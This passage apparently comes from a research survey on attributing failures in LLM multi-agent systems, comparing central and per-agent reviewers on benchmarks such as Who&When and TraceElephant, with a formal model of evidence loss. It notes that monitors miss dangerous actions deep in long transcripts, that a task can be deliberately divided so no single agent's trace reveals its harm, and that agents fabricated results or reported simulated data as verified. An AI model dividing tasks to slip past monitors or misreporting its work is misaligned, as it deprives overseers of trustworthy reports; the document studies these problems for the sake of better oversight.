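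Neither using a stronger model nor giving the model the correct answer helped reliably. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, gave mixed results on the long logs. With all-at-once reading, o1 was more accurate than GPT-4o at identifying the step (10.3% against 4.4%) but less accurate at identifying the agent (41.4% against 54.3%). The researchers write that the correct answer improved every score, but two step scores in their table are higher without it. Asking the model to explain its choice did help, and without that request, agent accuracy for all-at-once reading fell by 7.4 points on the short logs.

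The scores were more useful in aggregate. All three methods selected Magentic-One's web-browsing agent most often as the one responsible, and it was also the most common answer in the human labels. That might be enough for a developer who only wants to know which agent to improve first, although a reviewer that always blamed the agent with the most visible trouble might have produced the same ranking.

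### TraceElephant and the value of inputs

TraceElephant, published in April 2026, tests the same skill on complete records. Of its 220 failed runs, 85 come from CaptainAgent teams, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single-agent programming system. For SWE-Agent, Chen and colleagues treat the planning, coordination and tool-use parts as separate agents.

They added two reviewers to the three reading orders. One navigates the record with tools: it can list the outputs of all steps, open the full input and output of any one step, and submit an answer. The other starts from up to three suspects that the first one proposes. It re-runs the team from each suspect step, steers that step away from the mistake, and checks whether the next three steps improve. GPT-4o did the reviewing, and the averages give equal weight to the three systems:

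| Reviewer | Agent, answer given | Step, answer given | Agent, no answer | Step, no answer |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| All at once | 62.2% | 28.1% | 58.0% | 22.7% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% | 54.0% | 12.5% |
| Binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% | 37.4% | 9.1% |
| Navigates the record | 65.9% | 30.3% | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Also re-runs the team | 66.7% | 33.3% | 60.6% | 27.6% |

When the reviewer was given the task's correct answer, navigating the record improved accuracy in identifying the responsible step by about two percentage points over reading everything at once, and re-running added three more. In a set of 220 runs, these gains amount to roughly five and seven extra runs. Re-running could in principle do more, because it is the only method here that tests a suspected error rather than only reasoning about it. But it covers only three steps, which is too few to show that the corrected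 run would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues stop there because later steps add random variation, and because many runs fail through the design of the whole system, so even a good correction may not rescue them. If such failures are common, the idea of a single decisive error doesn't fit those runs well.

The contents of the record affected accuracy more than how the model went through it. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs, step accuracy for all-at-once reading fell from 28% to 18%, and agent accuracy fell from 62% to 54%. When they also removed what they call metadata, which describes the agents' prompts and tools and the system's design, step accuracy was 16% and agent accuracy was 51%. The navigating reviewer's step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. The paper reports this as a 76% gain from full records, which is the relative increase from 17% to 30%.

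Accuracy was higher with inputs than without them, even though inputs make a record much longer and dilution alone would have lowered accuracy. The added evidence therefore helped more than the added length hurt. In the invented run, for instance, only the inputs prove that the planner had received the unit it left out.

The removal test on TraceElephant is better evidence of the effect of missing inputs than a comparison with Who&When, because everything else stays the same. Chen and colleagues say that their scores without inputs and metadata largely match those on Who&When, and conclude that the missing inputs explain the difference between the benchmarks. But they compare their 16% only with the 12.5% to 13.5% that all-at-once reading scored on Who&When's short logs. The same method scored 3.5% to 5.3% on Who&When's Magentic-One logs.

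In Magentic-One, accuracy also depended on when the fault happened. Chen and colleagues split the faults into an early, a middle and a late third, and the reviewer found 8% of the early faults, 19% of the middle ones and 52% of the late ones. In the long-context tests, by contrast, models used evidence in the middle least well. CaptainAgent and SWE-Agent showed no clear change from early to late. Position in the text is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the differences in Magentic-One.

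Chen and colleagues think the effect comes from the delay between a mistake and its visible consequences. Magentic-One explores and replans at length, so a badly divided task can cause trouble only many steps later, while a late fault tends to produce a contradiction or a crash soon after. This explanation seems right insofar as it can account for why the effect appears in only one system. It also implies that this system's failures are mostly hard to trace, because most of them begin early. The planner's omission at step 61 of the invented run is similarly hard to trace, because nobody notices it before the program is finished.

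### Why the benchmarks disagree about step-by-step reading

On Who&When, step-by-step reading was the best of the three orders at finding steps, but on TraceElephant, all-at-once reading beat it by more than 11 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause is TraceElephant's longer runs, which average 20.5 model calls for CaptainAgent and 29.3 for Magentic-One, against 9.6 and 28.8 in Who&When. The text that accumulates during step-by-step reading would then outgrow what the model can use.

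This explanation has two problems. First, a step-by-step prompt never contains more of the log than an all-at-once prompt, because only the last step-by-step prompt contains the whole log and the earlier ones are shorter. If length were the only problem, all-at-once reading should suffer at least as much. Second, the number of calls for Magentic-One is almost the same in both benchmarks, yet the ranking reverses. With the correct answer given, step-by-step reading scored 7.0% and all-at-once reading 5.3% on Who&When, while on TraceElephant they scored 20.9% and 25.2%.

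More steps could still hurt step-by-step reading in another way, because each one is another chance for a false alarm. The SWE-Agent results point in this direction. Step-by-step reading found the right step in only 6.8% of SWE-Agent's runs, against 29.6% for all-at-once reading, but named the right component almost as often (61.4% against 63.6%). A programming agent typically makes several attempts at the same piece of code, so a reviewer that stopped at the first flawed attempt would blame the right component but the wrong step.

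The labels probably matter as well. Who&When labels the earliest decisive error, which suits a reviewer that stops at the first mistake it notices. TraceElephant takes agents' roles into account, so it can blame a later agent that should have caught the mistake. A reviewer that stopped at the original mistake then gets no credit.

The choice of model does not explain the disagreement. Both benchmarks relied mainly on GPT-4o, and *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Who&When comparison with six other models. On the long logs, step-by-step reading found more faults than all-at-once reading with all six, averaging 13.5% against 3.7%. With GPT-5, the figures were 13.8% and 3.4%. On the short logs, step-by-step reading did better with five of the six.

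A third benchmark, TracerTraj, has runs from six systems that do programming, mathematics and general tasks. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on it in *ASCon*. The model was more accurate when it read the log step by step than when it read it all at once, both at naming the responsible agent (68.0% against 59.8%) and at naming the step (22.4% against 20.5%). So the early finding that reading the whole log at once is better for naming agents does not hold generally either.

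To settle this, someone would have to run both reading orders on the same logs, with the inputs shown and hidden, and score the results by both labelling rules. Chen and colleagues came close with their removal test, but they report results only for all-at-once reading and the navigating reviewer, and say that the other methods behaved similarly. Until then, false alarms and the labelling rule look like better explanations than text length.

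### Scores since then, and current models

Most later researchers have kept to Who&When, and its step scores have risen a great deal:

| Reviewer | Model | Logs, short and long | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Step by step (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 126 and 58 | 27.8% | 13.8% |
| DCFA, correct answer given (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 126 and 58 | 47.6% | 24.1% |
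| EMFA (Liao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 126 and 58 | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Direct prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 63 and 28 | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Direct prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 and 28 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Direct prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 63 and 28 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which has the highest step scores among methods tested on all 184 logs without being given the correct answer. EMFA traces how errors spread from step to step, then compares up to four suspects. Across both groups of logs, it found the right step in about 45% of cases and the right agent in 69%. On the long logs, it beat the previous best method by 3.45 points, a difference of two logs. Liao and colleagues report that its step accuracy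 held up fairly well on the longest logs, where the 2025 methods had found almost none of the right steps.

EMFA got these results with GPT-4o, the model that had done so badly in 2025, which means much of the early failure came from how researchers used the model. Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, scored lower with the same method, at 25% to 29% on the long logs and about 40% on the short ones. EMFA also relies on rules for assigning responsibility, for example to the author of a plan or to the agent that carried it out. These rules may be overfitted to the model and labels they were written for, which is hard to detect with a benchmark of only 184 logs.

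Current models seem to reach similar scores without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five of them with direct prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra found the most responsible steps in the short logs, with 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 found the most in the long ones, with 39.3%. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long logs. None of the seven open models in the same table, which have at most 7 billion parameters, found more than 22% of the steps in short logs or 11% in long ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not rise consistently with a model's size or ability. That holds among the small models, but the weakest of the five large ones scored 43% and 25%, well above all of the small ones.

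These figures come from small samples. The percentages correspond to 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half of the benchmark, so Opus 4.8's 39.3% is 11 of the 28 long logs and the 35.7% of two other models is 10. The 95% confidence interval around 39.3% runs from about 24% to 58%. The large models probably read the logs step by step, since the small models' scores in that table match their step-by-step scores elsewhere in the paper, but the paper only calls the method direct prompting. Zheng and colleagues also accessed the large models through the software kit of Cursor, a programming tool, which may have added its own instructions or tools. Who&When and its labels have been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them.

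Even so, central reviewers have improved since 2025. Step-by-step reading with GPT-5 found 14% of the faults in the long logs, and GPT-5's successors found 25% to 36%, probably with the same simple method. A central reviewer can now usually point a developer to the right agent in a long log, but it still gets the exact step wrong more often than right. It could never reach 100% on the step, because expert annotators often disagree about it before they discuss it.

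Zheng and colleagues argue that models' internal activations contain more information about the faulty step than their answers reflect. For each small model, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes those activations as input, to identify the step labelled as faulty. With Qwen 7B, the probe found 47.6% of these steps in short logs and 28.6% in long logs, compared with 14.3% and 7.1% for the best prompt. But the probe was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, while the prompted model had none. The probe may therefore have learned which kinds of step the annotators tend to blame, which would raise its score without showing much about whether the model itself had identified the error.

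The highest step score on any of these benchmarks also depended on labelled examples from the same benchmark. Jiang and colleagues trained ASCon, a small specialised model, on 3,208 runs from TracerTraj. It found 63.3% of the faulty steps in 790 further runs from that benchmark, but only 20.1% on Who&When, for which it had no training. On Who&When, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 22.3% alone and 43.5% with ASCon's predictions added to its prompt.

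That is more than the two could have achieved by pooling their first choices. Even if they had never been right about the same log, and someone had always picked the better of the two answers, the total would have been 42.4%. The large model must also have gained from ASCon's scores for the other steps. A shortlist of suspect steps seems to help a central reviewer even when the top-ranked step is usually wrong.

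## What review of each agent alone cannot see

In local review, no reviewer has to read most of the long record that makes central review unreliable. But some faults don't show up in any single agent's trace, so even a careful local reviewer will miss them.

### Local and interaction evidence

Local evidence is any sign of a fault that a reviewer can recognise within a single agent trace. Interaction evidence is any sign that appears only when someone compares two or more traces. Hao and colleagues treat both as quantities. Agent i's trace contains an amount s_i of local evidence, and the joint record contains a further amount B of interaction evidence. If a reviewer who reads a text of length ℓ picks up a share ρ(ℓ) of the evidence in it, the local reviewers together recover

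V_local = ρ(ℓ₁)s₁ + … + ρ(ℓ_N)s_N

where ℓ_i is the length of agent i's trace. B is missing from the sum. Suppose a fault leaves ten clues, six inside single traces and four between them. Perfect local reviewers would find six, and no improvement in their reading would get them the other four.

Hao and colleagues assume that no single trace reveals interaction evidence, and the formula follows from that assumption. The invented cost-forecasting run, in which the planner dropped the unit from the researcher's figure, shows how well it holds. The traces a reviewer needs depend on the conclusion it wants to reach and on whether the log includes the agents' inputs:

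| Conclusion | Log of outputs only | Log with inputs |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The planner left out the unit | Researcher and planner | Planner |
| The coder used the wrong unit | Researcher and coder | Coder, and either researcher or planner |
| The omission caused the coder's mistake | No combination, since outputs do not show what the coder received | Planner and coder |
| The tester checked only against the specification | Tester | Tester |

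The planner's omission is interaction evidence in one kind of log and local evidence in the other. The coder's mistake is interaction evidence in both kinds, because the coder's trace never includes the correct unit.

### What local reviewers do well

Many faults leave evidence in the trace of the agent that made them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. In 42% of runs, an agent had enough information but made the wrong decision. In 26%, an agent made up a fact or a result, and in 11% it misread or dropped something in its own input. Some agents passed a tool a placeholder, such as a file path named "path_to_local_copy", and the tool reported success. In another run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the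 gyms as verified. A careful reviewer could spot either problem by reading only that agent's trace.

These shares are rough. Claude annotated the runs, one instance per run, and the researchers have not measured its agreement with human annotators. Most of the runs also come from Who&When, so they mainly represent two kinds of team.

Local reviewers can work at the same time, and together they need less computation than a central reviewer. In standard attention, a model compares each token with all earlier ones, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the record's length. In the invented run, reviewing four traces of 90,000 tokens separately therefore takes about a quarter of the attention computation needed for one record of 360,000 tokens.

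A developer can also tailor each reviewer to the role of the agent it reviews. The coder's reviewer could have tools for running code, and the tester's reviewer could have the tester's instructions, since those may determine whether the tester was at fault. In Hao and colleagues' system, the agents review their own traces, so they already have the context in which they worked. But an agent reviewing its own trace may repeat the misreading that caused the fault.

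### Faults that arise between agents

Information can be lost when one agent hands work to another, as the unit was in the invented run. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which one agent had the username format required for a login but did not pass it to its supervisor. A handoff can also change the whole task. In 10 of the 95 runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced, a manager garbled the question or substituted another when giving it to its team. The team could have answered the question it received perfectly, and a verifier working from the same brief would have approved the answer.

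Two agents can each edit a shared file correctly and still lose one of the edits. Suppose both open the same version of a settings file. One changes the currency and saves. The other then changes the tax rate and saves its own copy, which still has the old currency. Each trace shows a correct edit and a successful save. To find the lost change, a reviewer has to notice that both agents started from the same version. Software that refuses to save over a newer version would prevent the loss and put an error message in the second agent's trace, where its local reviewer could find it.

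In circular delegation, agents pass a request along until it returns to the agent that first sent it. A planner might ask a researcher for an exchange rate, the researcher might refer the question to an analyst, and the analyst might ask the planner. Each referral is reasonable on its own. The planner's trace contains both the request it sent and the one that came back, so its reviewer could notice the loop. The reviewer would probably miss it, though, if the request was reworded along the way, for example from "the exchange rate" to "our currency assumptions".

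A single stuck agent is easier to diagnose. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a simulated software company in which one agent sent a question to the wrong colleague, then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The agent's own trace shows both the wrong recipient and the wait.

Duplicated work can look like good work in every trace. If two agents pay the same invoice, each trace shows an approved invoice and a successful payment, so a reviewer who reads only one trace has nothing to object to. When the duplicated work is research, the only harm may be wasted effort.

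Agents can also exceed a team's limit while each stays within its own. Suppose a team of four agents may spend $3,000 in total, and each agent has a cap of $1,000. If each spends $900, they all obey their caps, but the team spends $3,600. With N agents, a cap of c for each guarantees a total of at most C only if Nc ≤ C. A cap of $750 would meet this condition, so local reviewers could enforce the team's limit by checking each agent separately. But an agent that needed $800 would then have to stop even if the others had spent almost nothing.

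An error can also seem confirmed because several agents repeat it. Suppose a researcher guesses the size of a market, an analyst uses the figure, and a writer cites the researcher and the analyst as two sources. If three sources are each wrong 20% of the time, all three are wrong together 0.8% of the time when they are independent, but 20% of the time when they repeat one guess. The writer's reviewer sees two agents agree and would have to follow the figure through the other agents' traces to learn that both relied on the same guess.

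*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem in debates, where several models answer the same question and revise their answers after reading one another's. When the initial majority was wrong, the group ended up with the right answer only about a third of the time. Hard questions could explain much of this, since models that fail a question once often fail it again. Larger teams did not significantly reduce failures, and groups of seven agents suppressed a correct minority answer more often than groups of three. Letting the agents retrieve outside evidence cut the failure rate on two question sets from 74.6% to 36.4%.

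### Two agents with one random bit each

In the extreme case, a local reviewer can do no better than guess whether a run is faulty. Suppose one agent holds a bit X and another holds a bit Y, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the other, and the run is faulty exactly when X ≠ Y. For instance, X could be the date format one agent writes in (day first or month first), and Y the format the other reads in. Neither format is wrong, but a mismatch turns 3 April into 4 March.

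The first agent's reviewer has only X. Whatever its value x,

P(faulty | X = x) = P(Y ≠ x) = ½

so any verdict is right half the time. A more capable model would do no better, because the trace contains no information about the fault. The control condition in Xu's experiment on leaked customer details, where monitors also stayed at 50%, worked the same way.

Two such reviewers do no better by voting. Let p_x be the probability that the first votes "faulty" when its bit is x, and q_y the probability that the second does so when its bit is y. If both agree, their vote stands, and a fair coin settles ties. The joint verdict is then "faulty" with probability (p_x + q_y)/2. Averaged over the four equally likely pairs of bits, the accuracy is

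½ + ⅛[(p₀ + q₁) + (p₁ + q₀) − (p₀ + q₀) − (p₁ + q₁)] = ½

because everything in the square brackets cancels.

Under a different voting rule, the reviewers could beat 50%, but only by using their votes to signal their bits instead of their opinions of the run. Suppose they agree in advance to vote "faulty" whenever their bit is 0, and one such vote is enough to condemn the run. The verdict is then wrong only when both bits are 0, so it is right 75% of the time. A reviewer that votes only on how likely it thinks a fault is has the same belief whichever bit it sees, so honest votes stay at 50% under any rule. If one reviewer told the other its bit, they would be right every time.

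Reading more traces does not remove the limit. If N agents each hold an independent fair bit, and the run is faulty when the bits add up to an odd number, a reviewer who reads N − 1 traces is still right only half the time.

This limit depends on both values being equally normal. Suppose each agent independently uses the day-first format 90% of the time. The two formats then differ, making the run faulty, in about 18% of runs. A month-first date is suspicious by itself, because the other agent probably uses day first. If each reviewer reports a fault whenever its own agent uses month first, and one report is enough, the verdict is wrong only when both agents use month first, which happens in 1% of runs. Setting a convention for dates, units or file versions therefore makes local review much more useful, because a departure from the convention is evidence of a fault that a reviewer can see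 in one agent's record.

### When only the combined traces imply a harm

Pramod and colleagues extend their misuse-monitoring benchmark to teams with a more general statement. Write τ⁽ʲ⁾ for the trace of agent j, h for a harm and ⊨ for "implies". When an orchestrator, the agent that hands out subtasks, sends each part of a task to a different agent, it can happen that

τ⁽ʲ⁾ ⊭ h for every one of these agents, but τ⁽¹⁾ ∪ … ∪ τ⁽ᵖ⁾ ⊨ h

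The harm can occur without anyone intending it. If h is the wrong forecast in the invented run, no single agent's trace implies h, but the four traces together do. Someone can also deliberately divide a task so that no single agent's part reveals the task's purpose.

This condition is much weaker than the one in the two-bit example. A trace that does not imply a harm can still make it likely, as the planner's trace does if it includes the message with the unit. A local reviewer therefore cannot be certain of the harm, but may have good reason to suspect it.

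Pramod and colleagues recommend watching the orchestrator's trace, which contains every request it sent. That works when the requests together reveal the harm. It would work less well for conflicting edits, which depend on what the agents did after receiving their requests. The recommendation is also untested, because each of the benchmark's roughly 6,200 transcripts follows a single agent.

Even a central reviewer may not have every agent's full trace. If another company runs one of the agents, the reviewer has the messages exchanged with that agent but no record of its other steps.

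### Adding the messages each agent received

Someone might object that local review looks weak here only because the reviewers have incomplete traces. A local reviewer could also read the messages its agent received, and reviewers do attribute failures more accurately when logs include inputs. This exposes some of the faults described above but leaves others hidden:

| Fault | What received messages add |
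| :- | :- |
| Lost unit | The planner's reviewer can find the omission, but not its effect on the program |
| Conflicting edits | Usually nothing, because the agents affect each other through the file |
| Circular delegation | The first sender's reviewer can find the loop if the request is still recognisable |
| Duplicated work | Enough to find it only if one agent heard about both jobs |
| Exceeded total | Enough to find it only if one agent received all the amounts |
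| Repeated error | A claim's immediate source, but not where that source got it |

Messages between agents help reviewers when they bring all the relevant information into one agent's trace. In the two-bit example, if the first agent had sent X to the second, the second agent's reviewer would have both bits and could find every fault. Without messages, the reviewers would still be guessing.

The results from Wang, Wen and colleagues suggest that messages and other inputs often bring enough information together in one agent's trace for a local reviewer to notice a problem. In 60 of their 95 failed runs, evidence against the mistaken belief had reached some agent, which either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on. A local reviewer with that agent's inputs would have had the same evidence. But the count may overstate what local review could catch, because it did not require the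 evidence and the mistaken belief to be in the same agent's trace.

Withheld information is harder to find. The reviewer of the agent that knew the username format has no reason to think anyone else needed it, and the supervisor's reviewer may find a failed login without learning that another agent could have prevented it. Cemri and colleagues warn that withheld, ignored and lost information can look alike. Checking the messages an agent received helps to distinguish ignored information from withheld information, since only ignored information appears in the agent's input.

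If every agent received every message, each local reviewer would have most of the links between agents but much more to read. Summaries might preserve some of those links with less reading.

### How often failures arise between agents

Published estimates differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. Most count failures by where they began or what form they took, not by whether a reviewer who sees only one agent would miss them.

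Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, MAST, divides failures into 14 modes, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. It draws on traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark based on the taxonomy, gives the number of annotated traces as 1,642. The six modes of misalignment between agents make up about 32% of the labelled failures. However, one of these modes, in which an agent's actions do not match its own reasoning, accounts for 13.2 percentage points, and a reviewer can find it in one trace. The other five make up about 19%. Withheld information, the mode closest to what review of each agent alone cannot see, accounts for less than 1%.

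An earlier breakdown, which *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) still cites, puts misalignment between agents at about 37%. The share evidently depends on the sample or on how annotators apply the categories. Still, the problem seems to go beyond poor instructions, since *ToMAS* reports that clearer role specifications reduce design failures but do not eliminate misalignment between agents.

A failure's category also does not always show whether the evidence is in one agent's trace or in the interaction between agents. "Task derailment" could describe an agent that strayed from its task by itself, which its own trace would show, or one that was given the wrong task. When Wang, Wen and colleagues applied the same labels to their runs, 9 of the 15 derailments began when a manager passed on the wrong task. In 6 of the 44 runs where a verifier approved something wrong, the original fault was a corrupted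 handoff.

By one count, only 8% of failed runs began with a coordination fault, which is encouraging for agent-by-agent review if the aim is to find the first mistake. Reconstructing how that mistake caused the failure is harder, because the mistake usually spread. Most often, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another, and the team then acted on it.

Pitre and colleagues compared 500 successful debates with failed ones, using automatic labels that matched human labels fairly closely in a separate check. The table gives the share of debates with each kind of error:

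| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreement reached too early | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong framing that persisted | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, so a reviewer that looked only for those errors could not tell the two apart. Some of the other differences are less informative than they seem, since a group that keeps a wrong framing to the end will almost always give a wrong answer. Debates are also a poor test of what agent-by-agent review would miss, because the agents read one another's answers and a single agent's trace, with its inputs, can contain much of the debate. A fault that arises between debaters can still leave evidence in one agent's trace. The study did not cover teams that work mainly through shared files,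 where other agents' work is less likely to appear in each agent's messages.

Some failures come from the software around the agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One logs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter had blocked a call by the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of those runs, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Who&When attributes 4 of those 25 failures to the orchestrator and 21 to other agents. Local reviewers could read every agent's trace and still not learn where the final answer came from, unless they also had the log of the surrounding software.

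## The trade-off between global coverage and local fidelity

A central reviewer misses more evidence as the record grows, but reviewing each agent separately misses evidence that arises between agents. Hao and colleagues compare these losses in a short formal model, then test the three kinds of review on real failed runs. Their formulas show how local review could outperform central review on long records, but not that it must. Local review did do better on long records in the experiment, though length may not be the only cause.

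### The formal model

In Hao and colleagues' model, V_local is the total evidence that local reviewers find in their own traces. Each finds a share ρ(ℓ) of the evidence in a text of ℓ tokens. To compare this with central review, Hao and colleagues assume that ρ falls as ℓ grows and is the same for every reviewer and for both local and interaction evidence. S is the local evidence in all the traces together, and B is the interaction evidence.

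If the joint record has L tokens, central review recovers

V_central = ρ(L)(S + B)

In review with exchange, the reviewers also learn about the links between agents from one another's findings. If ℓ* is the length of the text that a reviewer reads at this stage, the total is

V_exchange = V_local + ρ(ℓ*)B

On a short record, ρ is close to 1 for every reviewer, so central review recovers nearly S + B. Local review can never recover more than S, so central review recovers more if there is any interaction evidence.

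On a long record, ρ(L) is so small that central review recovers very little of S + B. Local reviewers each read a much shorter text and still recover a fair share of S, so local review recovers more overall. At some length in between, the two methods must recover the same amount.

Exchange beats local review at every length because it adds a positive amount to the same sum. It also beats central review as long as each reviewer reads less than the whole joint record at every stage, because every piece of evidence, whether local or about interactions, is then more likely to be recovered than it would be in a text of L tokens.

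These proofs take only a few lines, so the argument depends almost entirely on the premises.

### Four equal agents

Hao and colleagues' argument does not depend on one particular formula for ρ. For an example, let

ρ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + ℓ/100,000)

so that a reviewer uses half the evidence in a text of 100,000 tokens and a third of it in one of 200,000. Suppose four agents have traces of equal length, each with one unit of local evidence, and there are two units of interaction evidence, so S = 4 and B = 2. In review with exchange, each reviewer reads its own trace and a 5,000-token summary from each of the other three, which makes ℓ* = L/4 + 15,000. The amounts recovered, out of six, are:

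| Length of joint record | Central review | Local review | Review with exchange |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10,000 tokens | 5.45 | 3.90 | 5.60 |
| 40,000 tokens | 4.29 | 3.64 | 5.24 |
| 80,000 tokens | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.81 |
| 360,000 tokens | 1.30 | 2.11 | 3.08 |

Central and local review recover the same amount of evidence at 80,000 tokens. At 360,000 tokens, the length of the invented cost-forecasting run, local review recovers about 60% more evidence than central review. Local review still misses almost two-thirds of the evidence, including everything that arises between agents.

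The curve in this example is invented, since long-context tests mostly measure accuracy and do not supply a value for ρ.

### When local review never overtakes central review

A falling ρ is not enough to guarantee the reversal. If ρ starts at 100% and levels off at 80% as the text gets longer, then with S = 4 and B = 2, central review always recovers at least 4.8 units, while local review recovers at most 4. Central review stays ahead as long as ρ never falls below S/(S + B), which is two-thirds in this example. The proof for long records requires ρ to approach zero, but Hao and colleagues do not list this among their assumptions.

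Whether ρ approaches zero probably depends on the reviewer and the task. Some of Martin and Roger's monitors missed nearly every dangerous action deep inside a long transcript, but leading models can still recall single facts from texts of similar length. So ρ might stay high for faults that consist of one plain fact and fall close to zero for subtler ones.

Even a ρ that approaches zero may not produce a reversal, because the local reviewers' texts can grow too. If a team takes on more work by adding agents, each trace can stay short while the joint record grows. If the same four agents simply run for longer, all four traces grow with it. With the example's ρ and four equal traces, a local reviewer's share is

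ρ(L/4) / ρ(L) = (1 + L/100,000) / (1 + L/400,000)

times the central reviewer's. This ratio rises towards 4 but never reaches it. Central review has (S + B)/S times as much evidence to find, so once B is at least 3S, local review never catches up. For smaller values of B, the length at which the two tie depends heavily on how much interaction evidence there is:

| Interaction evidence B, with S = 4 | Central and local review tie at |
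| :- | :- |
| 1 | 36,000 tokens |
| 2 | 80,000 tokens |
| 4 | 200,000 tokens |
| 8 | 800,000 tokens |
| 12 or more | Never |

The result changes again if ρ(ℓ) = e^(−ℓ/100,000). The local reviewers' advantage then grows without limit, so there is always a length at which local and central review tie, about 54,000 tokens for B = 2 and about 185,000 for B = 12. Of the two curves, only this one allows local review to win in every team, but tests on short texts could hardly tell them apart. At 10,000 tokens, the earlier curve gives 90.9% and this one gives 90.5%.

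The tie also moves to a greater length when the reviewer improves. If the constant in the original formula were 1,000,000 instead of 100,000, so that a reviewer used half the evidence in a text of a million tokens, the tie for B = 2 would come at 800,000 tokens instead of 80,000. A length limit measured with one model may therefore be far too low for its successor.

### What the formulas leave out

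Using one ρ for both kinds of evidence is probably too generous to central review. A reviewer can use local evidence if it notices one passage, but to find the missing unit in the invented run, it has to notice at least two passages and connect them. Suppose it notices each of two passages independently with probability ρ(L). It then notices both with probability ρ(L)², and central review recovers

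ρ(L)S + ρ(L)²B

In the example with four equal agents, this moves the tie from 80,000 tokens to 50,000, which strengthens the case for a reversal.

The assumption that no single trace reveals interaction evidence underestimates local review if the traces include the messages each agent received. But including those messages also makes the traces longer. Suppose a joint record of 360,000 tokens contains each message once, while each agent's trace repeats the messages that agent received and so grows from 90,000 to 180,000 tokens. The local reviewers would then recover 1.43 units of local evidence, only slightly more than central review's total of 1.30, plus any interaction evidence the messages revealed.

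Traces are also rarely equal in length. An orchestrator that plans, delegates and checks can account for most of a record. If one agent had 270,000 of the 360,000 tokens, the other three had 30,000 each, and evidence were proportional to length, local review would recover 1.58 units instead of 2.11, because most of the evidence would be in the one trace that is still long.

Repetition, as well as length, affects how well a reviewer reads. A coding agent's trace may hold thirty drafts of the same function, and a mistake in one is hard to pick out among the near-copies. Dividing the record by agent removes the other agents' text but leaves all these drafts together. The local reviewer could therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes than a general test at the same length would suggest.

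V_local is also the sum of what four reviewers found separately. No single reviewer has all of those findings, and someone still has to combine them into one verdict. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025), a study of splitting long texts among several readers, separates three sources of error. Task noise depends on how well a task can be divided, model noise grows with the length of the text, and aggregator noise comes from combining the partial answers. Interaction evidence roughly corresponds to task noise, and the falling ρ corresponds to model noise, but Hao and colleagues' formulas have no term for aggregator noise.

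In the invented run, the planner's reviewer might find the missing unit and report a fault with 60% confidence. The tester's reviewer might report with 80% confidence that the tester never checked the figure against the accounts. A rule that picks the most confident report would select the tester. This would be wrong if fault is defined by the earliest decisive mistake, even though the planner's reviewer had found the right evidence.

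ρ(L) describes a central reviewer that reads the whole record in one pass. A reviewer that uses tools to navigate the record can reach any part of it without putting all of it into one prompt. It need not trade coverage for fidelity in the way the formulas describe, although it might never open the step that matters. The gain from using tools has been small so far. When Chen and colleagues gave them to GPT-4o, it found the responsible step in 30.3% of failed runs, compared with 28.1% when it read everything at once.

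### How much the summaries have to carry

The formula for exchange assumes that the reviewers' findings include all the interaction evidence, but real summaries leave things out. For example, the researcher's reviewer would have to mention that the costs were "in thousands of dollars", even though the researcher's trace contains no sign that this detail caused trouble.

If the summaries carry only a share q of the interaction evidence, exchange recovers

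V_local + qρ(ℓ*)B

At 40,000 tokens, the local reviewers in the example recover 3.64 units by themselves, and perfect summaries would add 1.60. Central review recovers 4.29, so exchanging summaries beats it only if q, the share of the 1.60 units that the summaries deliver, is more than about 41%. At 10,000 tokens, that threshold rises to about 91%. At 80,000 tokens or more, the local reviewers do at least as well as a central reviewer even if they exchange nothing useful.

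Exchanging summaries depends most on their quality when the record is short, which is also when a single central reading works well and takes few resources. On long records, the quality of the summaries determines how much exchanging them improves on local review.

This calculation assumes that each reviewer studies its own trace before the summaries arrive. If it instead first read the trace and summaries together, as one 25,000-token text, the added length would also reduce the local evidence it recovered. At 40,000 tokens, the summaries would then need to contain about 68% of the interaction evidence instead of 41%.

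### The test on TraceElephant

Hao and colleagues compared the three kinds of review on the 220 failed runs in TraceElephant. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer for all three and averaged each score over three attempts. They split the runs into 106 with up to 128,000 tokens and 114 with more. Every record fit in the reviewer's million-token context window, so truncation cannot explain the results.

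For central review, the model received the whole record as one text and returned an agent and a step in a single call.

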